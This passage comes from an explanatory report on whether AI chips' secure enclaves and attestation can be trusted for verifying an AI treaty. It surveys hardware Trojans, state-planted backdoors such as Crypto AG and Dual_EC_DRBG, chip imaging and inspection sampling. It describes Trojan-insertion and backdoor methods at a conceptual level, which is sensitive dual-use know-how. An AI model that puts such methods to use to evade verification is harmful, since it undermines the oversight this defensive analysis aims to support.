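| Layout files and masks | Anyone who can edit the files on their way to the foundry or inside it | Comparison of a finished chip with the layout | Very small changes |
| Fabrication | Foundry staff | Electrical tests, and microscope images of sample chips | Very small changes, or a special batch that nobody samples |
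| Packaging and testing | The packager or the test site | Repeat tests at another laboratory | A substitute chip that passes the same tests |
| Key injection | Staff who run the key equipment | None on the finished chip | A copied key |
| Shipping and repair | Shippers, resellers, repairers, intelligence agencies | Seals, inspection and the attestation report | Extra devices outside the chip |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, argues that someone can insert a Trojan circuit at only three points: when designing the chip, when combining it with other companies' blocks, and when fabricating it. The paper rates the danger at 10 if people at all three points conspire, 8 if everyone but the foundry does, and 6 if everyone but the designer does. These ratings rank the combinations but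 don't measure how much worse one is than another.

They rank the designer as the most dangerous because a designer knows which inputs are so rare that no test will include them. The checks on a finished chip mostly compare it with the manufacturer's design, so a chip that matches a sabotaged design would pass them. An auditor who distrusts the manufacturer would therefore have to review the design itself, which AMD, Intel and Nvidia keep secret.

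A sabotaged design tool could put a Trojan into the chip without the manufacturer's knowledge. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, count 717 possible attacks through chip-design software and rate 60 of them as highly feasible. These are combinations from a classification scheme rather than observed attacks, though the researchers carried out three of them on open-source tools. Large manufacturers mostly use commercial tools, but these also contain open-source components. Cadence, a leading supplier, acknowledged in its 2024 annual report that such components could expose its products to attack.

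*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) considers programming, repair and refurbishment the most likely points for someone to alter firmware, because legitimate reprogramming gives cover. Equipment has also been altered during shipping. Documents leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe US National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing implants and sending it on. A TEE offers some protection, since a replacement processor would lack a certified key and altered firmware should fail the signature check. But a device attached to the memory connections would not appear in the attestation report.

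### Changes too small to notice

Factories test chips for manufacturing defects, which occur at random. A saboteur can choose a change that the tests don't cover.

*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; extended from a 2013 conference paper) proposed a Trojan that adds no circuits. Transistors depend on dopants, small quantities of other elements that determine how each region of silicon conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can permanently fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 while leaving every wire in place. Comparing ordinary optical images of the chip with its layout would not reveal the change.

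The researchers tried this on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An attacker trying to guess one of its 128-bit numbers should face 2¹²⁸ possibilities. In the altered version, someone who knew about the change faced only 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A computer testing a million per second could try them all in about 72 minutes. The numbers still looked random to everyone else and passed NIST's statistical tests.

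The altered generator also passed its own built-in self-test. According to Becker and colleagues, Intel relied on this test and left out the usual test connections because they could undermine the generator's security. This was a sensible precaution, but it left outsiders with fewer ways to examine the circuit. If a chip made its own attestation key with this generator, whoever designed the Trojan could find the private key by testing each of the few billion candidates against the public key.

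Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not fabricate the altered chip. They were also too confident that nobody could see the change. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) had a chip made using the same principle and could tell the dopants apart with an electron microscope. This took up to 16 times as many images as checking a layer of wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) still describes detection as extremely difficult in practice on large, modern designs. It adds that circuits for detecting Trojans don't solve the problem, because the saboteur can alter those too.

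In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) fabricated a malicious processor using the OR1200, a simple open-source design, and a 65-nanometre process that was already about ten years old. Their Trojan stores a little electric charge each time a particular wire switches, and the charge slowly drains away. Ordinary software switches the wire too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written for the purpose can switch it often enough to trigger the Trojan, which then changes the bit that records whether a program has administrator's privileges.

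The added circuit took up less than 0.08% of the chip. It worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C, and none of a varied set of ordinary programs triggered it. A conventional digital version would have needed 91 standard components, while the analogue version needs as few as one. The simulations engineers use to check digital logic also do not detect the analogue version, because they represent only 0s and 1s.

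This kind of Trojan would suit a foundry working with the operator, because someone has to run the triggering program and the operator controls the software outside the protected virtual machine. On a chip with a TEE, the target might be a bit that controls isolation or debugging. But Yang and colleagues had the complete design of a small processor, and they acknowledge that a foundry would have to work out which wires to use from the layout alone. That would be much harder on a chip as complex as an H100, unless someone at the manufacturer helped. Manufacturers can also make the attack harder. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing a chip's wires so that this type of attack leaves evidence.

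A newer method adds nothing to the chip and doesn't change the foundry's normal doping process. Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for simple functions. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found that some cells with opposite functions look the same even in electron-microscope images. They swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, another small open-source processor, and three in a 65-nanometre layout. In simulation, both versions treated every program as if it had the highest privilege.

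A foundry can insert a Trojan by swapping cells instead of adding hardware. This makes the Trojan harder to find than Rekhi and colleagues expected, because they assumed the foundry would have to add hardware. Dorschel and colleagues think one person with access to the layout files could make the swap while the rest of the foundry worked as usual. Their example was crude, since any program that tried something forbidden would succeed and reveal the fault. Hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps. They also found that the manufacturer can defend against such swaps cheaply by avoiding cells that look alike.

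These experiments make a small, well-hidden Trojan technically plausible. However, none of them altered a commercial server processor, and none of the Trojans had to avoid detection by a manufacturer's own engineers.

### Suppliers that worked for a state

Governments have used suppliers of security products to spy on their customers before. The best-documented case, which lasted for decades, involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*.

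Customers had reason to suspect Crypto AG well before they had proof. Iran detained a company representative in 1992 and held him for months, and the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release. In DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, the intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom says the affair helped persuade the BND to leave the operation a year later. The company stayed in business until 2018.

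The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase, using the CIA's internal history. A nine-month inquiry by a Swiss parliamentary committee found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who was behind the company and had benefited from it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. One head of the Swiss service did not even tell his successor, according to the report of the Swiss Parliament (2021).

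Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating random numbers that NIST standardised in June 2006 and the NSA had helped to write. It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at each step. The generator multiplies Q by s to produce its output and multiplies P by s to produce the next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points arranged that P = d × Q and kept d private. Then

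s × P = s × (d × Q) = d × (s × Q)

so anyone who knows d can multiply the output point by d, obtain the next secret and predict everything that follows. The standard drops 16 bits from each output, but that leaves only 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, possibilities to try. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q alone.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out publicly in August 2007, 14 months after the standard appeared, but products kept using it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into a standard matching this one. NIST advised people to stop using it that month and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the standard the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.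 Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds d, although most cryptographers believe it does.

Someone else later exploited the same weakness. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that an intruder had changed the Q in Juniper's version of the generator, probably to decrypt customers' traffic.

The US government was open about the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls using a key unique to each chip. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key, and the halves could be combined when officials had legal authority to listen in. The government kept only the encryption algorithm secret, until 1998. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the government's access and still use the encryption.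 Few people wanted the chip, and the government had abandoned it by 1996.

The copies of Clipper's keys resemble Intel's copies of its processors' root provisioning keys, except that Intel keeps its copies for its own certificate service. Clipper's failure also suggests why a government that wanted access to a commercial product would prefer to keep that access secret. The other two cases differ in how much outsiders could inspect. Anyone could study the mathematics of Dual_EC_DRBG, and two researchers quickly found the weakness, but the algorithm was abandoned only after a leak six years later. Publishing a chip's design would make a backdoor easier to find, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted on the discovery.

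### What can a government make a company do?

A state could order a manufacturer to alter a chip instead of buying the company. The US government has several legal ways to compel help, but none clearly covers building a backdoor into a chip. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can order a company or another "specified person" to provide technical assistance with surveillance and keep it secret. But the Act covers surveillance of particular targets, and it is not obvious that the government could use it to make AMD certify a false key so that an American AI company could deceive Chinese inspectors.

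The closest public test came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate used the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to order Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The order was much like asking a chip manufacturer to sign special firmware for one customer. Apple publicly refused and prepared to fight the order in court. Another magistrate, in New York, rejected a similar request that month. The FBI dropped the San Bernardino case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government had this power.

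China's powers are broader on paper. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. Since September 2021, companies have also had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A Chinese chipmaker in Intel's position, with an unpatched flaw in its TEE, would have to tell its government months before customers had a fix.

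Lawyers acting for Huawei have argued that these laws don't oblige a company to install backdoors, partly because the intelligence law requires cooperation "in accordance with law". Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse, since Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. The ability to refuse seems the more important difference between the two countries. Apple could refuse, explain why to its customers and go to court, but it is hard to imagine Huawei doing the same if the Ministry of State Security made a demand.

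A Chinese auditor has reason to find this contrast less reassuring than an American would. The public learned of the Apple order because the Justice Department sought it in open court. A company might not be able to reveal a secret order, and the government would not need an order if the company agreed to help. The CIA owned Crypto AG, and RSA was allegedly paid to cooperate. The US government can also put pressure on chip manufacturers because it decides which advanced chips they may export. For the treaty to work, each side has to consider what the other's manufacturer might do voluntarily as well as what the law could force it to do.

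### Would a manufacturer take the risk?

A manufacturer has strong commercial reasons to refuse to add a backdoor, and little to gain from adding one. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell to customers worldwide, many of whom already worry about American surveillance. China's regulator has questioned Nvidia about backdoors without publishing proof of one. Evidence of a real backdoor would probably end sales to foreign governments and help rivals win customers.

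Past cases suggest the punishment may be milder than this. Crypto AG traded for 26 years after the arrest in Iran, and RSA and Juniper both survived. Large customers find it hard to replace a supplier, and the few companies that make leading AI chips face less competition than any of these three did. Still, Nvidia's shareholders would not accept the loss of their company, whereas the intelligence agencies that really owned Crypto AG could.

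Anyone who altered a chip would also have to keep staff quiet, which protects the auditor to varying degrees. Hundreds or thousands of engineers work on a server processor, and a change to the main design would have to go undetected through years of their reviews and tests. Employees do notice weaknesses, as one did at Crypto AG. According to the Washington Post, the company's chief executive fired an engineer in 1977 after the engineer had fixed weaknesses in machines sold to Syria and the NSA complained that it could no longer read the traffic. But by the Post's account, a company can remove a suspicious employee and still keep the secret, in this case for another four decades.

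Copying an attestation key or certifying a false one might take a few employees with access to the right equipment. Signing special firmware might take a few more. These attacks can target a single customer and start at short notice. A Trojan in the silicon takes years of planning and usually goes into every chip made from the same masks, including those that a rival laboratory buys and dissects. A state with the manufacturer's cooperation would therefore probably use keys or firmware, so the auditor should consider those attacks first.

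A Trojan makes more sense for someone without that cooperation, such as a foreign intelligence agency with an agent at the foundry or access to a design tool. It would also become more attractive to a manufacturer's home government if auditors registered keys directly and inspected firmware, because those measures would block easier attacks.

Nobody has publicly proved that a manufacturer put a deliberate backdoor in a commercial TEE. As of 2014, Becker and colleagues knew of no reported hardware Trojan in practice. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made by Supermicro, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has produced one of the boards.

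Inspectors who find something suspicious inside a chip may still not be able to tell why it is there. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. They had extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions. The manufacturer, Microsemi, said that there was no deliberate backdoor and that the functions were for internal testing. Most complex chips contain such test functions, so a saboteur could claim that a backdoor was one of them.

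The lack of a proven case is some evidence that deliberate backdoors in TEEs are rare, since many researchers have examined these chips and would become famous by finding one. It is weaker evidence against backdoors used only on a few important targets. A backdoor can also stay unproven for longer than these chips have existed. Crypto AG's customers waited 50 years for proof, and the first processors with AMD's SEV-SNP went on sale in 2021.

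## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

An auditor who distrusts the foundry can photograph the circuits of a finished chip and compare them with the layout the manufacturer sent for fabrication. This would test whether the foundry built the chip to the manufacturer's design, which is the fourth assumption behind an attestation report. Electrical tests cost less and leave the chip working, but they can miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. A photograph can show the altered circuit even if nobody triggers it.

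The main difficulty is that the parts are so small. Advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, so each transistor and its share of the wiring occupy a square about 100 nanometres (nm) wide. Single wires may be only a few nanometres across, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). At this density, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would fill a square nearly 3 centimetres wide. Recording one point every 4 nm across a single layer of that square would take about 50 trillion points.

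| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | A few nanometres | Thousands of images, even for small chips | An expensive microscope and skilled staff | No |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 40 hours for a tiny piece | A synchrotron | In principle |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | 10 hours for a tiny piece | A modified electron microscope | Not in the tests so far |
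| Infrared imaging | About 1,000 nm | Minutes for a whole chip | A camera costing $180 or more | Yes |

### Removing the layers

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can show the transistors in the newest chips, but only if they are at the surface. A laboratory therefore dissolves the packaging in acid, photographs the top layer, etches or polishes it away, and photographs the next. Fonseca and colleagues say the industry still uses electron microscopes for inspections that need the finest detail, even though they destroy the inspected area.

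Inspectors can save time by removing the silicon from the back of the chip until they reach the transistors. One layer of images then shows which logic gates the foundry placed and where. The images don't show the wiring above the gates, so a saboteur who only rerouted wires in the upper layers might go undetected.

### X-rays that can resolve a transistor

X-rays pass through silicon, so researchers can use them to image a buried layer without removing the layers above it. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam passes through a spot on the chip, and a detector behind it records how the circuits scattered the X-rays. This record, called a diffraction pattern, doesn't look like the circuits, so a computer has to reconstruct them. Researchers move the beam slightly between recordings so that each spot overlaps the last, and the overlap lets the computer search for a structure that would have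 produced all the patterns. Repeating the process with the chip at many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

In 2024, Tomas Aidukas of Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and colleagues reported in Nature that they had reached a resolution of 4 nm. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), the method had previously reached only about 15 nm, which was too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. The main obstacle was blur from a slight wobble in the beam. The team replaced each long exposure with several short ones, worked out the wobble from the differences between them, and corrected for it. Collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgrade to the synchrotron, the building-sized particle accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory cut this to one hour.

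Scanning a whole AI chip is still far out of reach. The researchers behind *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* took 12.5 hours to scan a piece of a 16-nanometre chip measuring 25 by 93 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A chip of 800 square millimetres contains about 340,000 such pieces, so one synchrotron instrument would need

340,000 × 12.5 hours ≈ 4.3 million hours

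or nearly 500 years. The first stage of processing took another 362 hours per piece on eight GPUs, although an inspector could spread that work over many more machines, and the purpose of the paper is to reduce both times. Even with the fortyfold speed-up that Physics Today describes, the scan would take about 12 years. Finer detail also needs more X-rays, so a scan at 4 nm would take longer than this.

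Scanning only the most sensitive circuits, such as the secure processor that holds the attestation key, would be more practical. At the same rate, one square millimetre would take about seven months, or less than a week with the fortyfold speed-up. A clean result would be good evidence that the scanned block matches its design, but it would not rule out a Trojan in the main processor that switched off the isolation between virtual machines.

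X-rays do not destroy the chip, and *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) lists the ability to image intact dies (the bare pieces of silicon) among the method's advantages. However, preparing the chip for imaging often damages it. *BeST* (2026) reports a scan of part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg, for which the die had first been exposed and thinned from the back. A server processor would probably not work after such treatment.

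Fonseca and colleagues, most of them at NIST, avoid the synchrotron by producing X-rays inside a modified electron microscope. With a new detector, they mapped a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They estimate that they could have produced a similar image in less than two hours. However, the chip was from the 130-nanometre generation, with wires 160 nm wide, and they had thinned it to six layers of circuits. Their resolution of 75 to 80 nm is nearly the width of the square available to a transistor on an advanced chip, so the method would not show the transistor's parts.

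### Infrared images of a working chip

In bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes a method meant to let ordinary users inspect a chip without removing it from its circuit board. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can detect some light in this range. Huang removes the infrared filter from a camera, shines a 1,070 nm light on the back of the chip, and photographs the reflections from the metal nearest the transistors.

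The cheapest version of Andrew "bunnie" Huang's chip-imaging system uses an inspection camera that costs about $180. His later machine takes images that each cover 0.8 mm of silicon, and software joins them into a picture of the whole chip, as bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes. An 800-square-millimetre chip would need about 1,250 of these images if they were square, plus extra images for overlap. According to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, an automated inspection takes minutes.

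IRIS trades resolution for this speed. Each pixel in Huang's sharpest published image is 1.13 micrometres wide, about as fine as this wavelength allows. On an advanced chip, one such pixel would cover more than 100 transistors. IRIS can therefore show that a chip has the right number of memory blocks in the right places, and that nobody has substituted a different chip or added a large circuit, but it can't reveal a swapped logic gate.

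Huang proposes designing chips so that a Trojan would have to be large. A chip could test itself and mix data from its normal operation into the test result, so a Trojan that faked the result would need to store that data too. He roughly estimates that a few bits of extra storage on a 28-nanometre chip would alter several square micrometres and visibly change the infrared reflections. Smaller transistors would require a longer test, and the method would help only with future chips whose manufacturers agreed to include the test.

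An advantage of IRIS over the finer methods is that the inspector can examine the chip actually in use. Many people handle a chip on its way back from a synchrotron, and someone could swap it. With IRIS, an inspector could photograph a processor in its server, although someone would first have to remove the cooler because the back of the silicon must be exposed. The inspector could return a year later and check that the server still contained the same kind of chip.

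### How many alterations do inspectors find?

The most thorough public test of inspection by electron microscope is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues presented in May 2023. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. Because nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The rest of the team then had to find the differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

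The researchers prepared the chips chemically and mechanically, took several thousand images of the lowest layers, and aligned them with the design files. Software then compared the standard cells one by one. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

The team found 37 of the 40 alterations, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells.

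In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images, looking at the 24 alterations in which Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. Their software locates the vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. It combines 50 examples of each cell type into a clean dot pattern, then flags any cell whose dots fit another type better than the type named in the design file.

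| Chip generation | Exchanges found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Exchanges found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every exchange, but bright flaws in the 65-nanometre images looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms. Using both methods together should help, because they tend to make different mistakes. Analysing the 28-nanometre chip took only about a day on a laptop, including a few hours of human review.

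In 2023 the Bochum team had hoped that cleaner images and better software would solve the problem on the smallest chip. Better software was enough to detect the three exchanges they had missed. But Moos had not deliberately chosen cells that looked alike, as a saboteur would. On the 28-nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different or even opposite functions but identical patterns of vias. Their software could not tell such a pair apart however sharp these images were. Methods that reveal the dopants in the silicon might, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive.

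Cells also looked more alike on the 28-nanometre chip than on the older ones, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue. That would make AI chips, which are several generations newer, harder to audit. In the researchers' test, leaving the five pairs out of the design made the circuit only 0.013% larger and 0.047% slower, but an auditor can't make this change to a chip that already exists.

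False alarms are probably a smaller obstacle. If an AI chip has a billion standard cells and software flags one in 3,000, someone would have to look at about 330,000 images. At ten seconds each, this would take one person some 930 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Photographing the chip would be harder, because a billion cells is more than 600 times as many as the four research chips had combined.

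### Whose layout does the auditor use?

Puschner's team had the original design files because one of its members had designed the chips. An auditor would have to get such files from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, which treat them as trade secrets. Manufacturers might allow inspectors to compare the chip with its design files on their premises, as they have allowed Google to read firmware. The inspectors would then need some assurance that the files were the ones the foundry received, not a version that someone had edited to match a sabotaged chip.

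Auditors can also compare chips with each other, which requires no help from the manufacturer. Dorschel and colleagues cite several earlier studies that looked for Trojans by comparing images of two chips. A Chinese auditor could buy an Nvidia GPU anonymously in one country, take another from an American data centre, and look for differences. This would work well against someone who altered chips for one customer, but it would miss a Trojan present in every chip, because the two chips would match.

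### How many chips would an auditor have to destroy?

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each altered chip has a 97% chance of not being in the sample. If k chips are altered, the chance of missing all of them is therefore about

0.97 × 0.97 × ... (k times) = 0.97ᵏ

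If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from a batch of 10,000 and 1% of the batch has been altered, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If only one chip in the batch has been altered, the chance of picking it is 3%.

| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
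| 100 | 95% | About 300 |

Destroying 300 chips costs 3% of what the operator paid for all 10,000. At $30,000 each, for example, that would be $9 million, not counting the microscopes. The parties to a treaty could afford this for a few large sites. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip, inspectors would have to destroy $285 million worth of chips, leaving only 500 in the data centre.

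How much this matters depends on how many chips a cheater must alter. To hide a training run above the EU's threshold, an operator would need to alter far more than 1% of the data centre, because a hundred H100s would take almost eight years to finish the run. Random sampling would probably catch that. But a single altered chip might be enough to read an outside evaluator's secret test questions, or to leak a key that many machines share, such as the VLEK that AMD offers to cloud companies.

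The arithmetic holds only if inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If the saboteur swapped two cells that look identical, all 300 chips would appear clean. A large sample makes it less likely that inspectors will pick only unaltered chips, but it doesn't help them find a change that their method can't detect. A Trojan in the foundry's masks would be in every chip, so it would be better to examine one chip with the best methods available than to examine 300 quickly.

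The choice of chips also has to be random. Inspectors should pick them without warning from machines already in use, because an operator who knew which racks they would visit could fill those with clean chips. The results apply only to the chips in place on the day of the visit, so chips installed later would need a new sample.

### Apple photographs every server

Apple already uses imaging to protect its Private Cloud Compute servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before it seals the server and turns on a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company watches. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data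 to a server without a certificate.

Apple avoids the sampling problem by checking every server. The check must leave the components intact, so it cannot involve removing their layers. Apple does not specify the method or resolution, but the images are probably most useful for finding an extra or substituted component, such as the implants the NSA added to network equipment in transit. They are unlikely to show a change to a few transistors.

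Apple also tries to limit what someone could gain by altering a single server. An outside company's relay hides each user's internet address, and the system that distributes requests has no information about who sent them. Someone who sabotaged one server would therefore see a small share of everyone's requests, but could not steer a chosen person's requests to it. AI evaluators could borrow this idea by sending their test questions to servers chosen at random. The developer would then have to alter many servers to see most of the questions, and a sample of servers taken for inspection would be more likely to include an altered one.

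Apple's imaging, like its public software log, gives weaker assurance to someone who distrusts Apple. An auditor could take the same steps with its own staff and equipment. The seals on the servers would also give some protection against the cheap physical attacks that TEE.fail demonstrated, as long as the inspectors checked them.

### What would a perfect image miss?

Even an image of every atom in a chip would not show whether an auditor should believe the chip's reports, because it would reveal little about the firmware. The chip loads most of its firmware from outside when it starts. The exception is the boot ROM, which is patterned into the silicon, so inspectors could in principle compare that pattern with the layout.

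Fuses are harder to check because the factory sets them after making the circuits. The layout shows where the fuses are, but not which ones the factory should have blown on a particular chip. Many fuses hold secrets that should differ on every chip, so there is no correct value to compare them with. An inspector who read those secrets would have the chip's keys and could forge its reports.

Imaging also doesn't help if the flaw is in the layout, because the chip would match the file. Puschner's and Dorschel's teams assume that the finished design is clean when it leaves the designer, because they look for changes made at the foundry. Neither team's method would have flagged the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited, since its weakness was part of Intel's and AMD's designs.

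## Would open hardware designs remove the need for trust?

Outsiders have to study a chip's design to find a flaw that the manufacturer designed into it. AMD, Intel and Nvidia keep most of their designs secret, but several groups now publish the designs of small security chips, and some of those chips are in products that anyone can buy.

An open design usually includes the circuit description, code that defines what the circuits do at each clock tick. It may also include the firmware, tests and documentation, but few projects publish the layout. GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, said in a 2026 presentation that buyers of closed silicon trust a vendor's claims, while with open silicon "you can verify them". How much buyers can verify differs across the five assumptions behind an attestation report.

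| Assumption | What outsiders can check in an open design | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only a genuine chip holds a certified key | How the circuits are supposed to create and guard the key | Whether the factory kept a copy, or someone certified a false key |
| The firmware does what its supplier claims | The source code, and whether it produces the binary that the supplier ships | Whether the chip honestly reports which binary it loaded |
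| The design enforces the isolation | The isolation circuits, if they are in the published part | Whether the closed circuits are sound |
| The foundry followed the design | A finished chip, if they have the layout and can photograph the circuits | Whether the chip contains changes that the images don't show |
| Nobody has tampered with the chip since | How well the design resists laboratory attacks | Whether someone has attacked this particular chip |

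### Open chips already on sale

OpenTitan is a design for a root-of-trust chip, which checks a computer's firmware as it starts and protects its cryptographic keys. Google has led the work for about seven years, the non-profit company lowRISC maintains the design, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton produces the first version. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later in the year. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* names two Dell laptops and says that only a small number of Chromebooks have the chip.

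The project runs more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. Google reports coverage above 90%, which means the tests exercise over 90% of the code and of the behaviours engineers listed for testing. Such testing makes ordinary bugs less likely, but a Trojan with a rare trigger could still escape detection, even if the lines containing it counted as covered.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has tested physical OpenTitan chips. Its paper *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes using lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause errors, and checking whether secret keys leak through side channels. The paper reports that the work identified vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but doesn't list them. Fraunhofer worked with Google and lowRISC on the evaluation and is now the OpenTitan coalition's testing partner, so it isn't a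 complete outsider. But the project publishes its catalogue of physical tests, so a sceptical government could repeat them in its own laboratory.

Buyers can also take ownership of an OpenTitan chip and control its firmware updates. This suits a company that doesn't want to depend on its supplier. Under a treaty, however, the buyer may be the operator under inspection, so the auditor would need to know exactly which firmware the operator had approved.

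The Prague company Tropic Square sells TROPIC01, a secure element (a chip that stores secrets and is meant to resist physical attack). The company publishes the chip's circuit description and firmware source code. TROPIC01 entered full production in October 2025. Trezor uses it in the Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys (Trezor, 2026).

Tropic Square gave samples of its TROPIC01 chip to Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes competing devices. In January 2026, Donjon reported that it had used a laser to make the chip run unauthorised firmware. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way to bypass another protection built into the circuits, and Donjon also found one after learning that it was possible. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.7 out of 10, because the attacker must have the chip, grind away its packaging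 and use laboratory equipment costing more than €30,000. The company offered firmware measures that reduce the risk and planned a corrected chip for late 2026.

These obstacles would deter someone who had stolen one wallet, but not a state that runs a data centre. The disclosure of the flaw is more encouraging, because a competitor examined the chip and the public heard about the result within about four months. But Tropic Square is withholding the full technical report until spring 2027, so users of an open chip can also spend months knowing less about a flaw than the manufacturer does.

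### Caliptra, a block for data-centre chips

OpenTitan's first version and TROPIC01 are separate chips that sit beside a computer's processor. Caliptra is more relevant to AI because manufacturers can build its circuits into a CPU, a GPU or another large chip. Four American companies, Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia, founded the project in 2022. It now belongs to the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, and publishes its specification, circuit description, boot ROM and firmware. Anyone can contribute or use the design, but the four founding companies decide major technical disputes by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

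Outside reviewers have examined Caliptra more than once. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess version 0.9, and the resulting *Public Report* (NCC Group, 2023) covers the boot ROM and the firmware that loads after it. Reviewers from the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme have since audited the circuits as well. Bryankel (2025) writes in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, that independent firms carry out formal verification and that the project publishes its test results.

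It is harder to find out which chips contain Caliptra. AMD and Nvidia helped to found the project, but there seems to be no public confirmation that any AI accelerator or server CPU now on sale includes it. The clearest examples are supporting chips:

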